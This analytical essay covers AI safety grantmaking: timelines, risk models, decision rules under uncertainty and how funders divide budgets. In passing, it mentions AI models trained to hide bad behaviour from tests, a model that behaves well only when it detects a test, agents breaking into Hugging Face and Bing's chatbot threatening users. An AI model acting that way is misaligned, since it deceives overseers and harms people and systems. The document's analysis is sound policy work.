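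In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that METR's evidence concerns AI research and can't show how quickly AI will surpass experts in other fields. Tadepalli also thinks extra computing power for experiments may explain about as much of Anthropic's speed-up as AI does. Tadepalli had earlier attributed the acceleration to a sevenfold gain in researchers' speed, which would imply that Anthropic would rather dismiss 98 percent of its researchers than give up its best models. When OpenAI's researchers were asked a similar question, they typically said they would give up 40 percent of their colleagues to keep the newest AI instead of an older model. Tadepalli calculates that this implies they work only about 1.3 times as fast.

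Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent. Mowshowitz considers a plan bad if it needs more time than that, and equally bad if it has no fallback for a later arrival. This gives a funder a reason not to put all the money into either column of the table.

### When to do safety research during rapid progress

Gan's model deals with timing within a short period of rapid progress, which begins when AI can automate coding and ends when AI surpasses top experts. One company divides its computing power, which doubles every six months. At full speed, the period lasts 18 months, and the company uses 50 percent of its computing power to make AI more capable, 5 percent for safety research and 45 percent for customers.

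A catastrophe in the model is a permanent loss of human control over AI. Gan takes the 75 percent probability of catastrophe at full speed from an example by the AI Futures Project. Half the danger comes from the time risky AI models spend in use, and half from the steps to more capable models. Three quarters of the danger comes in the second half of the rise in capability.

Safety research produces knowledge that reduces all later danger by the same proportion, so early discoveries protect more. The model adds up the danger over the whole period as H, and:

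**chance of catastrophe = 1 − e^(−H)**

At full speed, H is about 1.39, which gives a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Suppose researchers discover something that halves the danger from then on. If they find it at the start, H falls to 0.69 and the chance of catastrophe to 50 percent. If they find it when capability is halfway to the endpoint, a quarter of the danger has already passed, so H falls only to 0.87 and the chance to 58 percent. If they find it at the endpoint, H and the chance of catastrophe stay the same.

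Early safety work also takes less away from customers in this model, because the company has fewer chips and weaker AI models to offer them at the start. Gan's best plan that doesn't change the pace of development puts more than a third of the computing power into safety at first and returns to 5 percent by the halfway point. Customers lose services worth 11.5 percent of what they would have received over the 18 months, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 percent. A constant safety share with the same loss to customers lowers it only to about 58 percent.

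These results depend on Gan's assumptions. Gan assumed that safety research works well, setting its productivity so that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 40 percent. If the full-speed risk is 25 percent instead of 75, the best plan lowers it to 14 percent. In the main version of the model, Gan also assumed that the danger ends once AI surpasses top experts. In a version where the danger continues, one of the constant plans leaves the chance of catastrophe above 99 percent.

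Doing more safety work early is best unless such work becomes productive enough later. If its productivity grows in step with capability, a later start can be better only if productivity rises more than 3.16-fold over the period, and even that may not be enough. Funders considering saving their money face a similar question.

### Waiting for AI to do the research

If AI will soon do safety research cheaply, money saved today could buy much more of it later. The best support for this comes from *TasteVal* (2026), which tests how well AI models design experiments and interpret the results. A separate coding system runs the experiments in each of its eight AI research tasks, so programming skill doesn't affect the comparison. The models' efficiency in using computing power has doubled every 3 months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. Claude Opus 5.5 beat the baseline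 set by 24 human researchers, and the best AI agent cost about a thirtieth as much.

Another year at that rate would bring a 16-fold gain. But the test gives models a problem that someone else has chosen, with results that are easy to check. Most of the progress came from modest improvements to existing methods, not new ideas.

Models do much worse at inventing methods. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI asked models to invent a training technique as good as a recent human one they had never seen. The best attempts achieved 15 percent of the human technique's gain, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models averaged 65 percent on a wider set of Epoch's own work, including graphic design and planning research projects.

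These results suggest that AI may make some kinds of safety work cheap well before others. People can quickly check the results of filter tests. Alignment theory is a mixed case, because a computer can check a proof but can't easily check whether its assumptions fit real AI systems. A funder therefore has more reason to save money for large numbers of tests or proofs than for deciding what to test or prove.

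The main argument against saving is that the progress that makes research cheaper also brings the deadline closer. If research done a year from now has only a 35 percent chance of being in time, a dollar must buy nearly three times as much research then to make up for the wait.

Cheaper research also helps mainly with the first of the three steps in the worked example. Even if the research were certain to answer its question, the answer would still have to hold for later systems and developers would still have to use it, so the chance of success would rise from 8 percent to at most 16 percent.

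A large fall in price can even be a reason to spend most of the money now. Suppose AI could do the example's research next year for $10 million instead of $100 million. If the funder could split its budget, it could save $10 million for the research and spend the other $90 million on safeguards now. With a 35 percent chance that the research is still in time, the expected total is 90 + 0.35 × 80 = 118 units, more than safeguards alone would avert.

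Some preparation has to happen before safety research is automated, because people need ways to check research done by an AI before they rely on it, especially if that AI may have aims of its own. Lifland and colleagues think companies are not on track to align an AI that can replace their researchers. If they are right, funders who save all their money for automated research could buy safety work from a system nobody can trust. Money spent now on testing methods and on training people to judge results would make later automated work more useful.

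### Savings in AI shares

The amount available later also depends on the stock market. The $40 billion a year that Stan reported is a projection by Alexander Berger, chief executive of Coefficient Giving. It covers all American philanthropy, so AI safety would receive only part of it. Stan points out that funding for independent scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on what those companies are worth. Redwood Research, one of the groups that OpenAI brought in after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving.

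Shares in AI companies may be worth most when there is least time to spend the money. Suppose a donor holds $100 million in such shares for a year. Fast AI progress would double their value but leave only a 40 percent chance that research is still in time. Slow progress would halve their value and leave plenty of time. If the two are equally likely, the shares will be worth $125 million on average. But after allowing for the chance that the research comes too late, they are worth (200 × 0.4 + 50) ÷ 2 = $65 million, compared with $70 million for $100 million held in cash.

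The shares are the better choice if a dollar spent in time does more than 1.25 times as much good under fast progress as under slower progress. Cotton-Barratt's argument about diminishing returns suggests that it might, because fewer people would have worked on the problem by then.

If AI progress is slow, long theory projects are more likely to finish in time, but falling share prices could leave donors unable to pay for them. A donor can reduce this risk by selling some shares early and setting aside enough cash to cover several years of salaries.

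## Deciding when the probabilities cannot be agreed

Most of the calculations so far need a probability for each outcome. The worked example uses 8 percent, but a real funder would have to choose among estimates that differ enormously. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) cites a study in which people worried about AI put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 25 percent and sceptics put it at 0.1 percent. Averaging the two would give a number that neither group believes.

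### Randomness and ignorance

In roulette, nobody can predict where the ball will land, but everyone can work out the chance of each number. Under deep uncertainty, people can't agree on the probabilities or on a model for calculating them, and may not even agree on the possible outcomes.

Lohn uses a six-sided die to show how randomness and ignorance can mix. Suppose you have seen only three of its sides, one with a star and two blank. A reasonable estimate of the probability of rolling a star is 1/3, the share of visible sides that have one. However, the die could have as few as one star or as many as four. Lohn calls 1/6 the Belief in a star, which is the strength of the evidence for it, and 4/6 its Plausibility, which is one minus the strength of the evidence against it. The gap between them comes from ignorance. If you had seen all six sides, Belief, Plausibility and probability would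 be equal.

Two experts can give the same probability and mean very different things. One might be 25 percent certain that a catastrophe will happen and 75 percent certain that it won't. Another, with almost no evidence, might be 0.1 percent certain that it will happen and 0.3 percent certain that it won't, with the remaining 99.6 percent being ignorance. Both would answer "25 percent", because a quarter of the evidence each has points to a catastrophe.

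The research programme's 8 percent estimate could have the same problem. Suppose the funder can assign 2 percent of the probability to success and 23 percent to failure, but has no basis for assigning the remaining 75 percent (invented figures). Leaving out the unassigned 75 percent gives a single estimate of 2 ÷ 25, or 8 percent, but the chance of success could be anywhere from 2 to 77 percent. The research could then avert between 20 and 770 units on average, so the evidence doesn't show whether it would avert more than the safeguards' 100.

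Lohn warns that Belief and Plausibility aren't always limits on the probability, especially after analysts combine judgments from experts who contradict each other. In practice, anyone who asks an expert for a probability should also ask how strong the evidence is that the event will happen and, separately, that it won't.

### The case against using the estimates

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not rely on these probabilities at all. They consider three ways a forecaster could justify a probability to a sceptic.

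The most common way to estimate a probability is to count similar past cases, as car insurers do with accidents. Human extinction caused by AI has no similar past cases. People have suggested comparisons with animal extinctions and the industrial revolution, but neither helps anyone estimate the chance of losing control of a superhuman AI.

Another way to estimate a probability is to use a reliable theory. Astronomers can estimate the chance of a devastating asteroid impact because they have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from their sizes and frequency. AI risk depends on technical progress and government decisions, and nobody has a comparable theory of those.

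Estimates of AI risk then rest on the forecaster's own judgement, which varies widely. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which participants spent months trying to persuade each other. A quarter of the AI experts still put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12 percent or more, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent.

A forecaster's track record doesn't help much with rare events. Suppose one forecaster always gives the correct probability, and a more cautious one does the same but never goes below 1 percent. The cautious forecaster would overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take about 100 million forecasts to detect the difference with one common scoring rule, and about a trillion with another.

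Part of their argument applies only to governments, which need to justify restrictions to the people burdened by them. They accept that forecasts may help private decision makers, and a foundation doesn't restrict anyone's freedom by making a grant. But if the estimates are unreliable, they are just as unreliable for a foundation.

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that make sense under a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. A funder who followed this advice would support near-term safeguards and very little research that helps only if superhuman AI is dangerous. One reader of the essay replied that because the risk is uncertain, policies should also do some good if it is high. The reader also noted that Narayanan and Kapoor expect restrictions on AI development to increase existential risk, which is a confident claim about something they consider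 too uncertain to estimate.

Another reader raised a problem that better forecasts wouldn't solve. To know how much a grant would change the risk, a funder needs an idea of what would happen without it. For asteroids, this baseline is easy to define as the chance of an impact if nobody tries to deflect one. But AI companies already work on making their systems controllable because customers want products that do what they ask, so it is hard to say how much safety work would happen without the grant.

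A funder that refuses to estimate probabilities still has to choose what to fund. If the funder in the worked example calls the research's chance of success unknowable and then pays for the safeguards, it has made the same decision as someone who puts the chance below 10 percent. It may have other reasons, such as wanting results it can show to its board, but ignorance about the research is not by itself a reason to prefer the safeguards.

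### Break-even analysis

Break-even analysis starts from the decision instead of the forecast. Analysts calculate how likely success must be for the spending to pay, and then ask whether a probability that high is plausible. When both options cost the same, the formula is:

**break-even probability = benefit of the alternative ÷ benefit if the research succeeds**

In the worked example, this threshold is 10 percent, taken from the headroom calculation. Experts then only need to judge whether the chance is above or below 10 percent, which is easier than agreeing on a number. Their disagreement affects the choice only if some estimates are above 10 percent and others below. Experts whose estimates range from 0.1 to 5 percent differ by a factor of 50, but they would all choose the safeguards.

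One way to judge whether 10 percent is plausible is to consider how likely each of the three steps would have to be. If all three were equally likely, the research would need about a 46 percent chance of answering its question, and there would need to be the same chance that the answer holds for later systems and that developers adopt it, each given that the earlier steps succeeded. The break-even probability also depends on the size of the benefit. It doubles to 20 percent if success would avert only 500 units, and falls to 5 percent if success would avert 2,000.

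Some decisions stay the same across most of the disputed range of probabilities. If waiting has no downside, the $5 million pilot is worth its price whenever the research's chance of success is between about 2 and 27 percent. Someone who thinks the chance is 3 percent and someone who thinks it is 25 percent would choose different programmes today, but both should pay for the pilot first.

Gan reports a similar result for AI companies. In that model, a company can take extra computing power for safety research from customers alone or partly from work on making AI more capable. The better source depends on how much customers would gain once the period of rapid progress ends. The level of gain at which the better source changes is the same whether the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 or 75 percent, so people who disagree about the danger can still agree on where to get the computing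 power.

RAND's October 2025 report and the study that Society Speaks summarised both apply this reasoning to spending on AI safety. The result depends heavily on how much harm the spending could prevent. Suppose a government spends $10 billion on research to make AI more trustworthy. The table shows what the research would have to achieve to cover its cost, for incidents of different sizes. The amounts are illustrative and do not come from either study.

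| Harm from one incident | What $10 billion must achieve to break even |
|---|---|
| $100 million | Prevent 100 incidents |
| $1 billion | Prevent 10 incidents |
| $10 billion | Prevent 1 incident |
| $1 trillion | Lower the chance of an incident by 1 percentage point |
| The death of all 340 million Americans, at $10 million a life | Lower the chance by 1 in 340,000 |

The smaller incidents deserve more attention. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) cites plausible AI accidents that would cost from millions to billions of dollars, based on past cyber incidents, accidents and natural disasters. Jackson argues that such accidents may become normal, because companies are adding unpredictable AI systems to infrastructure already too complex for anyone to foresee every failure. If so, the research could pay for itself even without preventing a catastrophe, and incident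 records could give some evidence of whether it had paid for itself.

The reduction in extinction risk needed to break even is so small that almost any serious programme would pass. Break-even analysis, like headroom analysis, can therefore do little here to separate good proposals from bad ones.

### Rules that need no probabilities

Decision theorists have also developed rules that don't use probabilities. One is to choose the option with the best worst case. Another is to choose the option with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is how much less an option achieves than the best option would have achieved in the same circumstances.

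| Programme | If the research would succeed | If the research would fail | Worst case | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards | 100 units | 100 units | 100 units | 900 units |
| Research | 1,000 units | 0 units | 0 units | 100 units |

The rules lead to opposite choices. The safeguards have the better worst case, at 100 units compared with 0 for the research. But a funder who chooses the research can miss out on at most 100 units, compared with 900 for the safeguards, so the research has the lower maximum regret.

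Planning for the worst case makes sense for someone who faces an opponent looking for the weakest point, or who couldn't recover from a bad result. A foundation can usually survive a grant that achieves nothing. Under the worst-case rule, it would also reject the research even with a 99 percent chance of success, since the research could still fail. If it minimised regret instead, it would choose the research even with a one-in-a-million chance of success.

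Under the regret rule, the funder's choice can also depend on an option it rejects. Suppose a new group offers to prepare for a world in which nobody can align superhuman AI. Its work would avert 1,050 units if the research fails and none if the research succeeds. The greatest regret is now 950 units for the safeguards, 1,050 for the research and 1,000 for the new group. Under the rule, the funder should now choose the safeguards, although it would have chosen the research without the new group's offer.

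Both rules depend on which possibilities the funder lists. The trial by Hong and colleagues did not rule out that filters avert no harm from beginners using mid-2025 models. If the funder adds a case in which the safeguards avert nothing, both programmes have a worst case of 0 and the worst-case rule ranks them equally.

The worst-case rule can give the opposite answer if the funder counts the harm that remains instead of the harm its grant averts. Suppose, using invented totals, that without either grant there would be 1,500 units of harm in the futures where the research would succeed and 200 in the others.

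| Programme | Harm left if the research would succeed | Harm left if the research would fail |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards | 1,400 units | 100 units |
| Research | 500 units | 200 units |

The worst case is now 1,400 units of harm with the safeguards and 500 with the research, so the same rule favours the research. A cautious funder should pay for the safeguards if the aim is to be sure of doing some good, and for the research if the aim is to avoid the worst futures.

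Funders can also apply these rules to a range of probabilities instead of ignoring probability, so even rough agreement on the range can settle the choice. If everyone agrees that the research has a 5 to 12 percent chance of success, it averts 50 to 120 units on average. Choosing the research could then be worse by up to 50 units, and choosing the safeguards by up to 20, so both rules favour the safeguards. If the range is 1 to 30 percent, the possible losses are 90 units for the research and 200 for the safeguards, and the rules disagree again.

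*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), recommends using forecasts to build scenarios instead of arguing about exact probabilities. Defence planners prepare for an attack like those of September 11 even if they think it unlikely, and Sarma and colleagues want governments to prepare for the arrival of highly capable AI in the same way. They would focus on scenarios that are plausible, would have serious consequences and have not been adequately prepared for. This helps a government that can prepare for many scenarios at once, but a funder with $100 million and two applications still has to decide which scenario matters more. Calling a scenario "plausible" is also already a rough judgement of its probability.

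### Tiny chances of enormous benefits

Expected benefit gives strange results when the probabilities are very small and the possible benefits very large. Suppose a group asks the funder for $100 million to carry out a plan with a one-in-a-million chance of averting a billion units of harm. The plan's expected benefit is 1,000 units, ten times that of the safeguards. If the group then counts future generations and multiplies the benefit by a thousand, no ordinary safeguard could match its expected benefit.

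Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that believing in God is rational because even a tiny chance of an infinite reward outweighs any finite loss. They think this reasoning is why some people are convinced that AI risk should be society's top priority.

Poor estimates cause part of the problem. Nobody can tell whether an untested plan has a one-in-a-million or a one-in-a-billion chance of succeeding, and the optimizer's curse makes the highest estimates especially doubtful. A funder may also reasonably think that the larger the promised benefit, the less likely it is to materialize. These are reasons to change the estimates, but philosophers disagree about what to do even if the estimates are right.

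Some accept that the plan is better, a view known as fanaticism. In *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022), the philosopher Hayden Wilkinson argues that rejecting this view has even stranger consequences. One argument of this kind starts with a certain benefit of 100 units. Most people would instead accept a 90 percent chance of 1,000 units. They might then accept an 81 percent chance of 10,000 units, and so on. After 132 such trades, the chance is below one in a million and the benefit is 10¹³⁴ units. If every trade is an improvement, the final gamble seems better than the certain benefit.

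Someone who rejects that conclusion has two main options. They can say that at some point no increase in the benefit, however large, could make up for a slightly lower chance of getting it. Or they can deny that a series of improvements always leads to something better. Both positions are hard to defend, though many people find them easier to accept than fanaticism.

Another response is to ignore very small probabilities. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon suggested treating any chance below 1 in 10,000 as zero. This would rule out the one-in-a-million plan, but the result depends on how people divide up an action. Suppose 1,000 donors each pay $100,000 towards the research programme, and each contribution adds equally to its 8 percent chance of success. Each adds a chance of 1 in 12,500, so under Buffon's rule every donor should consider the contribution worthless, even though the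 contributions together would avert 80 units on average.

This matters for AI safety because a single grant may change the risk very little even if the risk is large. The surveyed AI safety leaders' median estimate of 25 percent is far too high for a Pascal's wager. But if $1 billion of work lowers the chance of extinction by 1 in 40,000, as in the earlier comparison with health charities, then $1 million lowers it by about 1 in 40 million. A funder that ignores all chances this small would have to reject small grants to efforts it considers worthwhile as a whole.

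A funder could instead be averse to risk. In *Risk and Rationality* (2013), the philosopher Lara Buchak argues that it can be rational to give worse outcomes more weight than their probability. One version of this squares the chance of getting the better outcome. The research's 8 percent chance of success then counts as 0.64 percent, so its value falls from 80 units to 6.4. The research would need about a 32 percent chance of success to match the safeguards. The value of the one-in-a-million plan falls from 1,000 units to 0.001.

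Risk aversion is easier to justify for a person's own savings than for a foundation's grants. Someone who loses their savings has to live with the result, whereas a foundation makes many grants that benefit different people, so successes and failures partly offset each other. This argument is weaker for a single huge grant, or if all the grants depend on the same assumption about future AI.

As with the worst-case rule, the choice also depends on what the funder is cautious about. If it applies the same squared weights to the total remaining harm, using the invented totals above, the weighted harm is about 300 units with the safeguards and 246 with the research. A risk-averse funder could therefore prefer the research for the same reason people buy insurance, which usually pays out nothing but helps most when things go badly.

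### How much evidence to demand

Governments face the same problem when deciding how much evidence to require before acting on AI risks. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that too high a standard of evidence leads governments to neglect some risks and makes it harder to collect the evidence they lack.

Their main reason is that the available evidence is not a fair sample of the dangers. Researchers can easily test whether a chatbot makes openly racist remarks, but its subtler biases and its effects on society are much harder to measure. Companies also choose what to reveal. After Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, the company never published a report explaining what had gone wrong. A good record can also mislead if the first serious failure is a disaster. The space shuttle Challenger flew successfully nine times before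 it exploded in 1986.

A funder who insists on measured results will have the same bias and will nearly always choose filters over alignment theory.

Casper and colleagues also point out that tobacco and fossil fuel companies used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. They note that *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, by Bommasani and others, did not disclose that five of its 17 authors had industry ties. These undisclosed ties are a good reason to examine the article's argument carefully, but they don't show that it is wrong.

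The article says that governments should have strong evidence of the risks if they pursue policies that commit them heavily. Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, took a similar position when he vetoed a state AI safety bill, saying that regulation must be based on empirical evidence and science. The investor Martin Casado first wants to know how much risk AI adds beyond that of existing computer systems.

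Medicine provides good support for this side. Doctors had a plausible reason to prescribe drugs that steadied the heartbeat, but the drugs killed patients. Weakly supported measures can also waste money that would have done more good elsewhere, which may often be true of training staff to recognise fraudulent emails. If a government imposes burdensome restrictions because of a danger that never appears, people may lose trust and be less willing to listen to the next warning. Narayanan and Kapoor add that the burden often falls on particular groups, such as people who would benefit from open-weight models, and that a government owes those people an explanation.

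In the worked example, suppose the funder supports research only if it is more likely than not to succeed. If the research has a 40 percent chance of success, the funder rejects it and averts 100 units instead of an average of 400. Now suppose the funder supports any research with a plausible story. If the chance is really 2 percent, the funder averts an average of 20 units instead of 100. The right standard therefore depends on how much is at stake on each side, which a fixed rule such as "more likely than not" leaves out.

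The two sides disagree less about measures that produce evidence. Casper and colleagues propose 15 regulatory goals to help people identify, study and debate AI risks, and think governments should start with these. Bommasani and colleagues also call for incident reporting, testing and monitoring, although they don't specify what regulators should do about them. The disagreement is harder to resolve for measures that are expensive and difficult to reverse, because a mistake in either direction could be serious.

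The International AI Safety Report, which about 100 experts wrote for governments, describes an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early on limited evidence may adopt ineffective or unnecessary measures. If they wait for stronger evidence, society may be unprepared, or it may be too late to reduce the risk, especially if AI abilities improve suddenly. The report describes two approaches that might help. Developers could be required to show that a model is safe before releasing it, or governments and companies could agree in advance on measures to take if particular evidence appears.

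Sarma and colleagues suggest concrete triggers for reconsidering plans, such as AI systems completing software projects of several weeks on their own, or automating more than half of AI research. A funder could set similar triggers for moving money between programmes. Triggers suit measures that are quick to introduce, such as filters and limits on access to a model. A three-year theory programme may have to start before any trigger is met, so the funder must still decide on it using the evidence available now.

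## From separate assessments to a divided budget

So far, the funder in the worked example has had to give all $100 million to either the safeguards or the research. Most real funders can pay for some of each. To divide the money well, they need to know how much each programme would achieve with different shares of the budget.

### Comparing the next dollar

A programme usually funds its best ideas and most suitable people first. Later money goes to weaker ideas and harder searches for staff, so each extra dollar tends to achieve less. A funder dividing a budget should therefore compare what the next dollar would achieve in each programme, since the average for all the money a programme has received can be a poor guide.

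Suppose safeguards that receive $x million avert 10√x units of harm on average, and research that receives $y million averts 8√y. These invented formulas match the earlier figures, in which the whole $100 million averts 100 units if spent on safeguards and 80 if spent on research.

If the safeguards get the full budget, they avert an average of one unit per $1 million, but the last $1 million averts only about 0.5 units. The first $1 million of research would avert 8 units. Moving the safeguards' last $1 million to research therefore gains about 7.5 units, even though research looks worse when the two programmes are compared at the full budget.

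The funder should keep moving money until the next dollar achieves the same in both programmes. A little more money averts harm at a rate of 5 ÷ √x units per $1 million for safeguards and 4 ÷ √y for research, so the best split satisfies:

**5 ÷ √x = 4 ÷ √y, where x + y = 100**

This gives y = 0.64x, so x is 100 ÷ 1.64, or about 61, and y is about 39. The safeguards then avert 78 units and the research 50, for a total of 128.

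| Safeguards | Research | Expected harm averted |
|---|---|---|
| $100M | $0 | 100 units |
| $80M | $20M | 125 units |
| $61M | $39M | 128 units |
| $50M | $50M | 127 units |
| $40M | $60M | 125 units |
| $0 | $100M | 80 units |

The exact split hardly matters here. Any division that gives safeguards between $40 million and $80 million comes within 3 units of the best.

Dividing the money also limits the loss when the funder misjudges the research's chance of success. Suppose the funder chooses the 61 to 39 split because it thinks the fully funded research has an 8 percent chance of success. If the true chance is 4 percent, the best split is 86 to 14, and the funder averts about 5 fewer units than it could have. If the true chance is 16 percent, the best split is 28 to 72, and the funder averts about 11 fewer. Giving everything to safeguards would have averted 8 fewer units than the best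 split in the first case and 89 fewer in the second.

Some funders already consider how an applicant could use additional money, as well as the cost-effectiveness of its existing work. ARM Fund, which makes grants to reduce AI risk, describes this approach in *Our grantmaking process*.

### When splitting the money is a mistake

If returns don't diminish, the funder should put everything into the better programme. When every $1 million averts 1 unit through safeguards and 0.8 through research, each $1 million moved to research averts 0.2 fewer units. A donor with $100,000 is nearly in this position, because such a small gift barely changes what the next dollar would achieve. So small donors can reasonably give everything to one project even if the field needs a mixture.

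Suppose the research has start-up costs of $30 million for hiring and equipment, averts no harm until that money is spent, and follows the formula only for spending beyond it. The best split is then about $43 million for safeguards and $57 million for research, which averts a total of 107 units of harm. The safeguards avert an average of 1.5 units per $1 million and the research only 0.7, but an extra dollar would avert the same amount of harm in either. A funder who cut the research because of its lower average would therefore avert less harm overall.

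If the start-up cost were above about $39 million, the funder would do better to pay only for safeguards. So when a project has a minimum size, the funder has to equalise the benefit of the next dollar across the options and also compare the best split with giving that project nothing. Several funders together might be able to start a large project that none of them should start alone.

### How safeguards and research affect each other

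The formulas treat the two programmes as separate, but money for one can make the other more useful. Filters and monitors produce records of attacks and failures that researchers can study. Good security can stop criminals from stealing a dangerous model while researchers work on aligning its successors. Research can in turn produce new safeguards.

Suppose each $1 million spent on safeguards makes the research 0.5 percent more productive, because researchers get better data. The best total rises from 128 to about 143 units, but the best share for safeguards rises only from 61 percent to about 63 percent. The split changes little because both kinds of spending become more valuable. Spending on safeguards now also improves the research, and each research dollar achieves more.

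Safeguards and research can also overlap. If both would prevent the same attack, the funder should count the benefit once.

Two projects may also fail for the same reason. Suppose a filter and an alignment method each fail to stop a certain type of attack 20 percent of the time. If their failures are independent, both fail 4 percent of the time. Now suppose that 10 percent of the time something defeats both at once, such as a model that behaves well only when it detects a test. If each still fails 20 percent of the time overall, and their other failures are independent, both fail about 11 percent of the time. A funder looking for protection should therefore ask whether two projects rely on the same assumption, even if one is a safeguard and the other is theory.

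Other funders' spending can change the split much more. If other funders already spend $50 million on safeguards and nothing on research, this funder should give about $41 million to safeguards and $59 million to research. If others already spend more than about $156 million on safeguards, it should give everything to research. *My grantmaking strategy for surviving superintelligence* makes a grantmaker's case for funding only work that might delay or avert unaligned superintelligence. A one-sided strategy like this can make sense for one funder among many.

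Funders have difficulty finding out what others have paid for. As *We're building grantmaking.ai* points out, outsiders can't tell whether a project has all the money it needs or will close without another $30,000. Funders sometimes guess from the project's size. *Manifund 2025 Regrants* explains that the largest funders probably already know about an organisation that has raised more than $1 million, so a smaller funder may do more good by looking elsewhere.

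### Interpretability, which promises both benefits

Interpretability research, the study of a model's internal workings, is hard to assign to one side of the budget because it may help with both current and later models. Researchers have trained models to hide bad behaviour from ordinary tests and then detected it from the models' internal activity.

A funder can count both benefits, as long as it also counts what the money would otherwise do. In the worked example, taking $10 million away from the best split would reduce the benefit by about 6.6 units. If an interpretability project at that price would avert 4 units soon and, on average, 4 units later (invented figures), the two benefits together would justify the grant, though neither would alone. If the later benefit were only 2 units, the total would be 6 and the project would not be worth funding.

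Barez and colleagues, many of whom work on interpretability themselves, warn that heavy spending on interpretability could leave AI systems less safe if it takes money from measures that reduce risk more. They want investors to estimate how much safety a large interpretability project would add compared with other uses of the same resources.

One reason for their concern is the amount of computing required. Training one type of analysis tool on a model with 9 billion parameters can take thousands of hours on specialised chips, and the leading models are far larger. Another reason is that an explanation can look complete and still be wrong. Researchers studying how small networks learned a particular kind of algebra published one explanation, then a second that showed the first was incomplete, then a third that showed both were incomplete. Barez and colleagues also think that the belief that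 understanding a model makes it safer is largely untested.

Interpretability research can be pragmatic, aiming at particular safety tasks, or ambitious, aiming to understand models completely. A funder could judge pragmatic projects by whether they catch failures that cheaper tests miss. For ambitious projects, it would need the same kind of estimate as for alignment theory, and it shouldn't treat a promising monitor as evidence that complete understanding is possible.

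### How large funders choose

Coefficient Giving divides its money among worldviews before it compares individual AI grants. A worldview is a set of beliefs and values, such as the view that the long-term future matters most or that animal suffering deserves much more weight. In 2016 Holden Karnofsky, who then led the foundation, described this approach as worldview diversification. The foundation puts substantial money behind each worldview it finds plausible, so that a small change in its beliefs doesn't shift the whole budget.

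These budgets keep malaria and animal welfare programmes from competing directly with AI safety, but they don't settle how much AI safety money should go to filters or theory. Within AI, Coefficient Giving has teams for different topics, whose work covers both early and late arrivals of advanced AI, and a separate team that plans for an arrival within a few years. Fixed budgets can leave one team funding weak projects while another turns down better ones.

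Through *Project Tailwind*, a call for founders, Coefficient Giving also pays people to start organisations working on basic problems "that no one owns". Because of diminishing returns, a funder would expect its first dollars to achieve the most on neglected problems, although some are neglected because nobody can solve them. The project's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists grants of $200,000 to $2 million for testing an idea, $2 million to $20 million for launching an organisation, and $20 million to more than $200 million for expansion. Promising applicants submit a proposal and then have a short pitch meeting, after which Coefficient Giving aims to decide quickly.

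The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) comes closer to comparing the value of the next dollar across applicants. In its 2025 round, it asked twelve assessors to estimate how the value of giving each applicant more money would change as the applicant's grant grew (SFF, 2025). Jaan Tallinn, who provided the money, similarly estimated the value of giving each assessor more of it to allocate. Software used these estimates to simulate how the assessors would spend the budget, and Tallinn could adjust the results.

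Giving each assessor a share of the budget can fund different projects than averaging their opinions. Suppose one assessor values the next dollar at 10 if it goes to a theory project and 6 if it goes to a filter, while another values it at 0 for the theory project and 6 for the filter. The filter has the higher average, 6 to 5, so averaging would send the dollar there. If each assessor controls half the money, the first still funds the theory project.

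In 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with superhuman AI, received a recommendation of about $1.6 million, nearly all of it from the three assessors in one specialised track. A simulated assessor that used everyone's average valuations recommended nothing for it. SFF's method therefore protects unusual bets, but it can also fund projects that most assessors think are useless or harmful.

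SFF (2025) also simulated how extra money from other donors would be divided. METR, which tests AI models, would get $220,000 of an extra $5 million and $1.21 million of an extra $15 million. SecureBio, which works on biological threats, would get $780,000 and $950,000 respectively. SecureBio would thus get more of the first $5 million and METR more of the next $10 million, which a single ranking of the two would not show.

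The OpenAI Foundation has published less about how it chooses. Its AI resilience programme covers biological threats, cyberattacks, the safety of AI models, and AI's effects on young people, so it could pay for both safeguards and research on future systems. As of November 1, Manifund found no way to apply for the Foundation's AI safety money. Without a list of the programme's grants, outsiders can't judge how the Foundation weighs one kind of work against another.

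### How far to trust published breakdowns

Few published figures divide AI safety funding by type of work. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) reports that 86 percent of SFF's recommended money went to AI and 7 percent to biosecurity. The author briefly reviewed the websites of 89 organisations and assigned each to one or two causes. This method is good enough to show that AI received most of the money, but it doesn't separate safeguards from research on future systems. Reading the grants more carefully wouldn't show which projects the money would pay for, because SFF recommended most of it as general support.

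Longterm Wiki's *Coefficient Giving* reports that 68 percent of the foundation's AI safety spending in 2024, which it puts at about $50 million, went to evaluations and benchmarks. The foundation's own total for that year is $168 million across technical safety, security and building up the field. The two totals may cover different kinds of work, but 68 percent of $50 million is about $34 million, which is only about 20 percent of $168 million. The percentage is therefore useful only to readers who know which grants it covers.

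Missing grants can distort a breakdown even when the classification is sound. Manifund found that Coefficient Giving's public database omitted its $160 million grant to Resolution. The database listed $240.6 million in 2026 grants from the foundation's main AI fund. The Resolution grant would make up 40 percent of the total if it were added. A breakdown based on the database alone could therefore greatly understate spending on alignment theory.

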